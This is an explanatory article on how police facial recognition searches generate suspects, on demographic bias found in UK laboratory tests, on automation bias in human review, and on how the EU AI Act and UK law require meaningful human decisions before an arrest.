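# Human review of police facial recognition matches and automation bias in criminal investigations

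## How a facial recognition search produces a suspect

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. Police use it mainly to identify unknown people. An officer submits a picture from a crime scene, and the software returns photographs of known people who resemble the person in it. Any of those people may be innocent, so police rules, and increasingly the law, require a human to check the result before anyone acts on it. The European Union requires such a check in its AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The check has a well-known weakness called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to overlook or discount contrary evidence.

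Much of the public evidence about these searches comes from British and American police, although the AI Act does not bind them. Britain is a convenient example because its government has described the procedure step by step and published laboratory tests of the algorithms.

### From the CCTV still to the investigating officer

Suppose a camera films a robbery and nobody recognises the robber. An officer takes a still from the footage and submits this picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, for a search. Searching with an image recorded earlier is called retrospective facial recognition. The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) lists CCTV, phones, dashcams, video doorbells and social media as typical sources of these images.

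The still goes to the Police National Database, an intelligence system shared by forces across the United Kingdom. Its gallery, the stored photographs of known people, consists of custody images, which police take of people they detain. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system puts the total at about 19 million images. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) puts the searchable portion at 16 million, including many duplicates, and reports that police are unlawfully keeping hundreds of thousands of images in the database. A search can therefore return someone who has no conviction.

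The software locates the face in the probe image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Early systems compared the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, and the Scottish Commissioner still describes the database's search in terms of the distance between the eyes. Current systems learn their own representation instead of relying on such measurements, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains. Developers show a neural network pairs of photographs and adjust its parameters, typically tens of millions of them, so that two pictures of the same person score higher and pictures of two different people score lower. After enough training, the network produces similar templates for the same face under different lighting and from different angles. A reviewer cannot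 tell from the template which features made two faces score as alike.

Next the software compares the probe's template with those in the gallery and gives each comparison a similarity score. The officer sees a candidate list, ranked from the highest score down. Two settings determine who appears on it: a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match, and a maximum number of results, which is 50 on the Police National Database. A "match" here means only a person whom the system proposes as a possible identity, and a false match is a wrong proposal.

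A specially trained operator, the reviewer, then compares the pictures by eye. Some matches are easy to dismiss. The Scottish Commissioner's example is a search for an older, bald white man that brings up a young Black woman with a full head of hair. Most are harder to dismiss. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the database's algorithm by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, found that most false matches belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image.

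If the reviewer accepts a match, it passes to the investigating officer, who looks at the images again and considers the other evidence in the case. Home Office policy treats the result as intelligence, not evidence. Investigators must look for corroborating evidence that links the person to the crime and does not derive from the match or from facial resemblance. The accepted match is an investigative lead, which justifies further inquiry but not, by itself, an arrest. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy uses the same term and describes leads as the product of both automated comparison and human analysis.

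Live facial recognition compares the faces of people filmed in a public place with a watchlist of people whom police want to find. If a score exceeds the threshold, the software alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. The gallery is far smaller than in a retrospective search, often thousands of faces, but the software runs a new search for every passer-by, and an officer has to judge the alert while the person is still within reach. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 live alerts in London in 2024–25 were correct. That record is weak evidence of how accurate retrospective searches are, because they compare poorer pictures with millions of faces.

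### Why a search returns matches when the offender is absent

The software ranks the photographs in the gallery by score, whether or not the offender is among them. Without a score threshold, a search for a person who has never been in custody returns a full candidate list in which every entry is a false match.

A threshold removes most of these, but a large gallery works against it, because each additional photograph is another chance for a stranger to score highly. For an offender who is not in the gallery, the expected number is a simple product:

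*expected false matches = gallery size × false match rate per comparison*

The false match rate per comparison is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. POST gives the size of the database as 16.5 million facial records. If the rate were one in a million, a figure used here for illustration and not measured from the British system, a single search would produce about 16 false matches on average. At one in 100 million, the average would be 0.165, and up to about one search in six would still return at least one false match.

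These strangers are the few people, out of millions, whose photographs the software scored as most like the probe image, and many will also look like the offender to the reviewer. People make many mistakes when comparing unfamiliar faces, even under better conditions than these.

Each manufacturer chooses its own scale for the score, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of having the right person. The algorithm now in the Police National Database has thresholds between 0 and 1, while its intended replacement produced scores above 18,000 in testing. A threshold chosen for one product is therefore not valid for another. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had complained that Essex Police took a live recognition threshold of 0.6 from tests of a different company's software.

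A common scale would not solve the problem either, because the chance that a match is correct also depends on how often offenders are in the gallery. In the British tests, at one threshold and with a gallery of about 180,000 images, an algorithm found the right person in 99% of searches when that person was in the gallery and returned a false match in 2.7% of searches when the person was not. At those rates, if half of the offenders in 1,000 searches are in the gallery, about 495 searches return the right person and about 14 return only strangers. If just 2% are in the gallery, the same algorithm at the same threshold returns the right person in about 20 searches and only strangers in about 26, so more than half of the results point to someone innocent.

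Nobody publishes the true proportion for British searches. Police Scotland obtained 57 leads from 3,813 searches of the database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. This suggests that the offender is often missing from the database or can't be found in it, though poor-quality Scottish custody images may explain part of the low number of leads. Some products attach a confidence level to each match, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that these levels may not correspond to the probability that the match is right.

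### What the British laboratory tests found

In December 2025, the Home Office published test results for both the Cognitec algorithm that police were using on the Police National Database and an Idemia algorithm it had bought as a replacement. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* noted that the Cognitec version dated from 2020 and that the company had updated it several times since.

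The National Physical Laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from police cadets. It mixed their reference pictures with some 180,000 real custody images, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men). It ran 3,513 searches in which the volunteer's own picture was among the images searched and 3,914 in which it was not. With no minimum similarity score, the Cognitec algorithm ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

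The other searches produced worse results. The table gives percentages by the group that the person in the probe image belongs to.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In gallery: right person found** | 91.9 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| **Not in gallery: false match returned** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| Black women | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |
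| Black men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

These rates are per search, not per comparison. The national gallery is about ninety times larger than the test gallery, so at the same threshold more searches would probably return a false match. How many more depends on whose pictures the national gallery holds and on the quality of the probe images.

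At 0.80, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. All of these gaps were statistically significant except the one between Black and Asian subjects. The direction of the gaps is more reliable than the exact ratios. The 9.9% rate for Black women is based on 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and the rates for white people are so close to zero that dividing by them gives very large, unstable ratios.

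These errors harm people in the gallery, because their names go to the police. Which people are wrongly matched depends partly on whom police search for. When the National Physical Laboratory gave every group an equal share of the probe images, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and white men 4%. When it weighted the probes to resemble British arrest figures, the shares became 9% and 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probe images can matter more than the algorithm's own bias. The bias can still harm a Black woman whose photograph is in the gallery, because a search for another Black woman remains much more likely to return a false match than a search for a white woman.

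Raising the threshold would have removed most of the disparity. Police chiefs raised it after learning of the bias in September 2024 but reversed the decision the following month, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained of losing leads. Neither the number of lost leads that were false matches nor the current threshold is public. The Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, the range in which the disparities appear. An inspectorate report of November 2026 found that bias in the algorithm remained, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*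 (2026).

The replacement algorithm did much better on the same photographs. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the lowest score for a correct match was 3981 and the highest for a false one was 3051, so any threshold between them gave perfect results for every group. Lower thresholds produced errors. At 2010, 9.1% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match, compared with 3.2% for white women, though the differences by ethnicity were no longer statistically significant. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of these results, police can change the national threshold as a matter of operational policy, so even with a better algorithm they could again accept less accuracy to get more leads.

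Both tests also used good photographs, with large, in-focus faces and about 200 pixels between the eyes. A CCTV still may show a small, blurred face from above. The laboratory acknowledged that scores shift with image quality, so police may need to adjust the threshold. The clear gap in the Idemia results may well disappear with ordinary crime-scene images.

### Three decisions after the search

Between the candidate list and an arrest, people make three decisions that are easy to confuse. First, the reviewer decides whether to accept the match. This means judging whether two pictures could show the same person, and it involves no knowledge of the crime. The investigating officer then decides whether to investigate the person, for instance by checking where they were at the time. A lead can be enough to justify this, provided the officer is ready to drop it. Finally, the officer decides whether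 to arrest the person, which requires grounds to suspect that they committed the offence. A resemblance between two photographs does not provide those grounds. The government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* states that the ordinary procedures for evidence and arrest apply to retrospective matches, and that an officer responding to a live alert must form reasonable grounds before arresting anyone.

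At each point a person can reject or disregard the system's output, but automation bias can discourage them from doing so. A reviewer may look for likenesses in the face at the top of the list and miss a difference in the ears. An investigating officer may treat the second look as a formality because the software and a trained colleague already seem to agree, although the colleague formed that opinion in response to the software's output. An officer considering an arrest may explain away an alibi. According to the Federation of American Scientists, even attentive people can fail because the software is often more accurate than they are and its errors fall on the hardest images.

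The Home Office nevertheless relies on visual checks by the reviewer and the investigating officer to protect the public from the bias the tests revealed. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that the guidance for Police Scotland's users of the database did not cover automation bias. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithm and did not examine whether reviewers correct its errors.

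## What the EU AI Act forbids and what it permits

British police check facial recognition matches mainly as a matter of policy, but the EU's AI Act makes two such safeguards law. Police may not arrest someone based on a match alone, and at least two people must confirm a match before police act on it, unless EU or national law exempts them from this second rule. The Act does not ban AI from criminal investigations. Its rules on searching recorded images will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

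The EU AI Act forbids police to take a "decision that produces an adverse legal effect on a person" based "solely on the output" of a remote biometric identification system. Article 5(3) applies this rule to live facial recognition, and Article 26(10) applies it to retrospective searches. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an account of the European Commission's guidelines on live use by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives arrest and imprisonment as examples of such effects.

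The prohibition is narrow. Officers can still investigate someone because of a match, and the rule does not cover other kinds of police software. Its scope also depends heavily on the word "solely", because the Act does not specify how much a person must add to the output.

The Act also contains no general rule that a human must take the final decision in a police investigation. That idea comes from recital 61, which is about courts. The text published by the Council of the European Union states that AI can support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain the purpose of a law and create no duties by themselves. Such a rule might not help a suspect much anyway, because an officer who decides to arrest someone solely on the basis of a match has still made the final decision.

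### Why live searches face stricter rules

Article 3 currently defines remote biometric identification as identifying people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The definition covers live and retrospective police searches, but not unlocking a phone with one's face, because the software only verifies a single claimed identity.

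Identification is "real-time" if capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. Identification after a short delay still counts as real-time, so police cannot avoid the stricter rules by holding footage for a few minutes. Every other remote system is "post-remote", the Act's term for retrospective facial recognition. The same equipment can do both, so its classification depends on how police use it.

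Article 5(1)(h) bans live identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's copy of the text, sets them out:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the crimes listed in Annex II, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for it.

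Before police can use live facial recognition under an exception, the member state must pass a law allowing it, and the police force must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system. In urgent cases, the force may register it later. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban does not cover a shop that scans its customers for known thieves on its own behalf, but the shop must follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

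Recital 32 justifies the strict rules on live use on the grounds that it can affect the private life of a large part of the population, make people feel constantly watched and deter them from gathering in public. It adds that the consequences are immediate, which leaves little opportunity for further checks or corrections. Police who search a recording have more time to check a match, at least in principle. The Act allows these searches but classifies them as "high-risk", which brings duties on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Recital 54 justifies this classification by the danger that inaccurate systems will discriminate, for instance by ethnicity, sex or age.

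| | Live | Retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Banned in public places, with three exceptions | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| **Who authorises it** | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court or an administrative authority subject to judicial review; nobody, for the first identification of a suspect |
| **Late requests** | Within 24 hours, in urgent cases only | Within 48 hours, with no test of urgency |
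| **Arrest on a match alone** | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **Reporting** | Police notify two authorities of each use | Police record each use in the case file and report annually |
| **Applies from** | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027, later for many existing systems |

### When police need permission to search recorded images

Article 26(10) requires authorisation when police search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime. Detectives might, for example, look for that person's face in recordings from a railway station. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must request authorisation in advance or "without undue delay and no later than 48 hours".

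The 48-hour deadline applies only to the request, and the text does not state when it begins. The natural reading is that it runs from the start of the search. Police may therefore already have a match when the authority considers the request. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. By then officers may have acted on a name, which they can still remember after the data is deleted.

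Police need no authorisation for the ordinary search, in which they have a picture of an offender but no name. The Act exempts the "initial identification of a potential suspect", provided that it is based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". Footage of someone emptying a till would qualify, but a picture of someone who walked past the shop an hour earlier probably would not, unless something else connected that person with the robbery. On this reading, police need such a fact before they search, so the match itself cannot supply it.

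The exception means that no outside authority examines the case when facial recognition first brings a wrong name into it. The exception still has some merit, because before the search police have no named suspect whose rights a judge could weigh, and the judge could not know how good the resulting match would be.

Police are excused only from seeking authorisation. They must still limit each search to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and they may never search in an "untargeted way". Each search needs some link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of an offence or a particular missing person. Under Recital 95, police should also limit searches to particular people, places and times and to a closed set of lawfully acquired footage, and they should not use retrospective searches to get round the restrictions on live ones.

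However, Article 26(10) does not limit the size of the gallery. A still from a robbery is linked to an offence no matter how many photographs police compare it with, so the Act does not remove the risk of false matches that comes with a large gallery.

Police must document every search in the case file. They must show this record on request to the national data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. Both authorities also receive annual reports, which may combine many searches. Police can withhold sensitive operational data, which is information that could jeopardise criminal proceedings if disclosed.

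The article does not list what the record must contain, so a force could argue that a note of the search is enough, without the rest of the candidate list or the reviewer's reasons. Article 26(6) separately requires police to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be less time than a case takes to reach trial. These limits matter because defendants can struggle to get meaningful information about police AI systems and to challenge the results in court, as recital 59 acknowledges. Member states may pass stricter laws on retrospective searches.

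### Crime prediction and other police software

Article 5(1)(d), on crime prediction, also uses the word "solely", but there it refers to the information behind a prediction. The provision bans AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits and characteristics. Recital 42 lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. It bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour.

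The Act lets police run a face search and act on the match once they have something more than the match, but it bans tools that make predictions based only on a profile. Companies may not sell a tool for this purpose, and police may not use one. Having an officer read the score and agree with it would probably not make the tool lawful, because the score would still be based only on the profile.

The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. It also does not cover an ordinary face search, which suggests who is in a picture but does not predict what that person will do.

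Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes several other police tools. Recital 59 mentions:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- software that evaluates the reliability of evidence;
- systems that estimate someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- predictions of offending that do not rest solely on profiling;
- profiling during the investigation of crimes.

Companies must design these tools so that people can oversee them, and police must assign competent staff to do so. But Article 26(10), which bans decisions based solely on a system's output, does not cover these tools, and the Act has no equivalent that does. Suppose a lie detector rates a suspect's alibi as false and officers arrest the suspect for that reason alone. The Act's oversight duties apply to the lie detector, but no such ban does. Any protection against the arrest must come from other law, such as the EU's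 data protection rules on automated decisions and national rules on arrest. Under Recital 63, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful.

### Two people have to confirm a match

Article 14(5) also bars police from taking any "action or decision" on the basis of an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Telephoning a suspect's employer counts as an action, just as an arrest does, even though the call has no legal effect on the suspect.

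The provider (the company or public body that develops the system) must either build the check into the software or specify a procedure for police to carry out. Article 26(1) then requires police to follow the provider's instructions for use.

Recital 73 justifies the two-person check by the "significant consequences" that an incorrect match can have for a person. To limit the burden, it allows both people to belong to the same organisation and one of them to be the person who ran the search, and an automatic log of their separate verifications can be sufficient. Neither the article nor the recital expressly requires the second person to work without knowing the first one's conclusion, though "separately" could be read that way. Knowing that conclusion may affect how many errors the second person catches.

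Two confirmations do not amount to corroboration, because both rest on facial resemblance.

The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Recital 73 refers only to the "specificities" of these areas and gives no test for when requiring two reviewers is disproportionate. Police can qualify for the exemption even though a false match can lead them to detain the wrong person. The exemption would not lift the ban on arresting someone on a match alone.

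Article 14 does not require a country to announce that it has exempted its police from the two-person check, so anyone who wants to know has to look in that country's legislation. Governments can still introduce an exemption before the requirement begins to apply. For live facial recognition, by contrast, member states must notify the Commission of their national rules within 30 days of adopting them.

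### Where and when the rules apply

Denmark and Ireland are partly exempt from these rules. Under recital 41, Denmark is not bound by the restrictions on live use, Article 26(10) or the ban on using profile-based crime prediction, as far as they concern the handling of personal data in police and criminal justice work. Under recital 40, the same provisions do not bind Ireland where it has stayed out of the relevant EU rules on police or judicial cooperation. These provisions rest on the EU's powers over data protection, and protocols to the EU treaties limit how far such rules bind the two countries in policing.

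Article 14(5) is on neither country's list of exemptions, so Irish and Danish police may have to get two people to confirm a match. But the Act's ban on arresting someone on that match alone does not bind them, though national law in either country may contain a similar ban.

The Act does not cover British and American police when they run searches for their own purposes. It can cover foreign users if the system's output is used in the EU, but it exempts foreign public authorities that work with European police under cooperation agreements if they offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

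The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The EU responded by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The delay covers law enforcement uses, according to the National Law Review.

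The postponement covers Articles 14 and 26, but the Omnibus did not change their wording. It kept the existing prohibitions in Article 5 and added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Another amendment softened the general duty in Article 4 to develop staff members' understanding of AI.

Many systems already in use will have longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The cutoff applies to the date when the first unit of a model reached the EU market or entered service there, so a police force could buy an older, unchanged model in 2028 and still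 have until 2030. Because this grace period covers users as well as suppliers, it also appears to delay the ban on arrests based solely on a retrospective match.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has restricted live facial recognition and banned crime prediction based solely on profiles. A live match cannot by itself justify an arrest. The Future of Privacy Forum presents confirmation by two people as part of the same protection, but that requirement is in Article 14(5), which has been postponed and, as of December 2026, does not yet bind police even for live matches.

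The AI Act does not yet apply either safeguard to retrospective searches. Police must instead follow the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for policing. Article 10 of the directive allows them to process biometric data only when it is strictly necessary, authorised by EU or national law, and subject to appropriate safeguards.

### A CCTV search after a robbery

Suppose a man robs a shop in 2028 in a member state bound by all of these provisions. The police use a system that first came on the market that year, so no grace period applies, and national law has not exempted them from the two-person check.

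A shop's camera records a robbery, and the next morning an officer submits a still as the probe image. The overnight gap makes this a retrospective search under Article 3, so Article 26(10) governs it. Because the footage shows the crime and police have no name yet, the officer needs no authorisation but must document the search in the case file. Searching for every customer who entered the shop that week would be much harder to defend, because the officer would have to show that this was strictly necessary for investigating the robbery.

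The gallery consists of custody photographs, and police need a legal basis in EU or national law to search it. Article 5(1)(e) bars them from using AI to build a larger gallery by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or CCTV footage.

The software returns a candidate list, and the reviewer accepts one match, a man who lives nearby. Article 14(5) requires a second competent person to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The investigating officer can then ask the man's employer where he was that evening. Article 26(10) forbids the officer from arresting him based on the match alone, and national law sets its own conditions for an arrest. If police trace stolen goods to him, that might be enough to meet both requirements.

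Now suppose that police do find other evidence, but the man has disappeared, and they want to search a week of railway station recordings for his face. He is now a known suspect, so the exception for a first identification no longer covers the search. The officers must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours.

Article 5 would apply if police searched for him with live cameras. They could do so only if the robbery fell under an offence in Annex II with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and if national law allowed live searches for that offence. They would also need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an urgent case they could start without it and request it within 24 hours. If officers then stopped a man who refused to give his name, they could use facial recognition to identify him, as far as EU or national law allowed. According to Recital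 33, the Act does not require prior authorisation for such a check.

If the robbery had taken place in December 2026, the Act would have governed the live search and prohibited building a gallery by scraping. Data protection law and national criminal procedure would have governed the search using the CCTV still, the second reviewer's confirmation and the arrest.

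## Why the law demands a human decision, and what counts as one

The AI Act's ban on arrests based solely on a match leaves open how much a person must add. That depends on why a human decision is required. Lawmakers, regulators and academics give at least five reasons, which support different safeguards. One way to test these reasons is to imagine software that compares faces more accurately than any reviewer.

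### What each reason requires

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* connect the ban to the presumption of innocence and the right to a defence. On this view, police should judge people on what they have done, and a match only suggests who is in a picture. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) describes a French investigation into damage to public buildings during the 2023 riots. Gendarmes loaded photographs of two suspects into video analysis software, which identified them, but the investigation later showed that neither had taken part in the offences. Perfect accuracy would not remove the objection, though the objection would matter less if the footage showed the crime itself. However, the objection is to thin evidence, so it applies as much to an officer who thinks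 hard about a match and then arrests someone on nothing else as it does to a computer.

People would also need the right to challenge a decision even if the software improved. If a system made only one mistake in a million searches, the person it wrongly picked out would still need a way to prove it. That requires someone who will disclose the grounds for the decision and reconsider them. The French gendarmes did not mention their search in the case file, so a defence lawyer reading the file would not have known there was anything to challenge. But a right to be heard by a person afterwards does not mean that a person must make the original decision. A reviewer's reasons are also not always better than the software's, since "the faces look alike" is hard to rebut too.

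Of the five reasons, only accountability requires a human to make the decision. A court can question an officer about the grounds for an arrest, and a police force can discipline that officer. Nobody can do either to software, however accurate it is. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, a response to a British government consultation, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues argue that human operators must "remain the ultimate decision-makers" and warn against turning them into the "long arm of the algorithm". The chief officer who bought the system can explain why the force uses it, but not whether there were grounds to arrest a particular man. The argument depends on the arresting officer having had a real choice, because an officer without one takes the blame for other people's decisions.

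The imbalance of power between police and suspect is a weak argument for requiring a human decision, because the officer who decides belongs to the stronger side and so does little to correct it. Outside control, such as a judge's authorisation, does more. The imbalance does explain why the rules for police are stricter than those for companies. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive* (2017), written by the EU's data protection authorities, rules out consent as a basis for automated police decisions because of this imbalance. Better software may even make the imbalance worse. Tracol cites *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Moscow police had violated a man's right to private life by using facial recognition to identify him and later to locate and arrest him, even though he was the man they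 were looking for.

The risk of error is the most familiar reason for requiring a human decision, and the one that better technology could weaken most. The Working Party values human intervention partly because automated decisions "may suffer from errors or bias". A human check reduces error only if people catch more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose, with invented figures, that software proposes 1,000 matches, 10 of them false, and that a reviewer rejects half of the false matches but also 2% of the correct ones. The reviewer protects 5 innocent people and loses about 20 correct leads. Many people would accept that trade-off. If only one of the 1,000 matches were false, the reviewer would still lose about 20 correct leads, but would have only an even chance of protecting one innocent person.

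If the software is better than any reviewer at comparing faces, then, a second look at the faces could do more harm than good. But an officer can still check evidence that the software doesn't have, such as whether the man was in hospital on the night of the robbery.

### From French courts to European police

The rule against automated decisions is much older than police facial recognition. A French law of 1978 prohibited automated court decisions and restricted other automated decisions with legal effects. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which some call the Kafka provision, adopted the idea and applied to companies and public bodies. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the European Commission's 1992 explanation that data processing can aid a decision, but "human judgment must have its place".

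The 1995 directive did not cover some public sector activities. A separate EU rule for police followed in 2008, but it covered only data that member states passed to each other. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 replaced that rule and also covers purely domestic investigations.

Article 11 of that directive requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. EU or national law may authorise such decisions if it provides appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Decisions that use biometric data also require suitable measures to protect the person's rights.

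The AI Act's ban is narrower than Article 11's because it applies only to remote biometric identification and only to adverse legal effects. It does not cover a decision that merely "significantly affects" someone. But it has no exception for decisions that national law authorises. Under the directive alone, a member state could in principle pass a law letting police act automatically on retrospective matches, if it met the directive's other conditions. Once Article 26(10) of the AI Act applies, such a law could no longer justify an arrest.

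The directive's phrase "based solely on automated processing" describes how someone reached a decision, while the AI Act's phrase "based solely on the output" can also describe the evidence for it. An officer can therefore make the decision to arrest someone and still base it solely on the machine's output.

### When human involvement is real

The Working Party considers human intervention significant only if the person has "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and reviews all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has supplied. A signature alone does not prove that anyone made a decision. An officer reviewing a face match needs more than permission to click "reject"; they need access to the images and the facts of the case, and must be able to stop the arrest.

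Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has taken a similar line. Its guidance for police, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, excludes "a token review". That guidance predates Britain's latest reform and is under review. A newer draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), goes into more detail. It concerns general data protection law, not the police rules, but both use the same test. According to the draft, the person should:

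- review the decision at a point when this can still change the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects this for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some people's cases unreviewed. Organisations should also record how the human took part. In the draft's example of real involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee's lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to give a warning.

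The ICO's guidance page *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which is part of taking the decision, from human intervention, which is a review of an automated decision afterwards. The timing matters particularly in policing, because an officer who first examines a match after an arrest can release the suspect but can no longer prevent the arrest.

A reviewer who meets all these criteria, including full authority and good training, may still accept false matches out of automation bias. The European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party, therefore does not regard a human in the loop as a sufficient safeguard, according to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*.

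### When an officer relies on someone else's match

The person who acts on a match is often not the person who produced it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar division of labour in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a case about credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It pointed out that its customers made the lending decisions.

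The CJEU (2023) held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could circumvent the law and customers would lose their right to an explanation. The credit agency would not owe them one because it had not decided anything, and the bank generally could not explain a score it had not calculated.

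The judgment interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so it does not directly bind police, whose investigations fall under the Law Enforcement Directive. But Article 11 of the directive uses nearly the same words and has a similar purpose. If officers arrested almost everyone whose match they received, a defence lawyer could argue that the match had determined the outcome, just as the credit score did.

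There are good arguments against extending the ruling that far. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, whereas a reviewer normally examines a match before an investigating officer receives it. An officer also needs legal grounds for an arrest, while a bank has much more freedom to refuse a loan. If the match counted as the decision, Article 11 could restrict the search as well as the arrest, even when police used the result only to decide whom to investigate.

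Much would depend on what officers do with matches. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behaved. A court hearing a police case would need similar evidence, such as how often officers reject the matches they receive. The most defensible lesson for policing is that a decision does not automatically count as human because a person is involved at the end of the process.

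Palmiotto (2024) argues in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a study of migration and asylum systems, that legal definitions of automated decisions miss the many systems that assist human decision-makers without replacing them. Facial recognition usually works this way. *SCHUFA* only partly solves this wider problem.

### Britain's statutory test

British law treats a police decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added this test to the Data Protection Act 2018 as part of new rules for police, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

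The legislation does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about which cases pass. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) criticises the same test in the parallel rules for companies. Because the standard is vague and adding a person can take a decision outside the safeguards, companies have an incentive to add one even if the process remains automated in practice. Police forces have the same incentive.

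For most kinds of data, British police may make a solely automated decision with serious consequences if they tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A stricter rule covers biometric identification, where the person must explicitly consent or a law must require or authorise the decision.

Police can set aside the safeguards when necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The stricter rule for biometric data still applies. But where a law authorises an automated decision, the first real human assessment could come after the police have acted.

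| | Law Enforcement Directive | AI Act | UK Data Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
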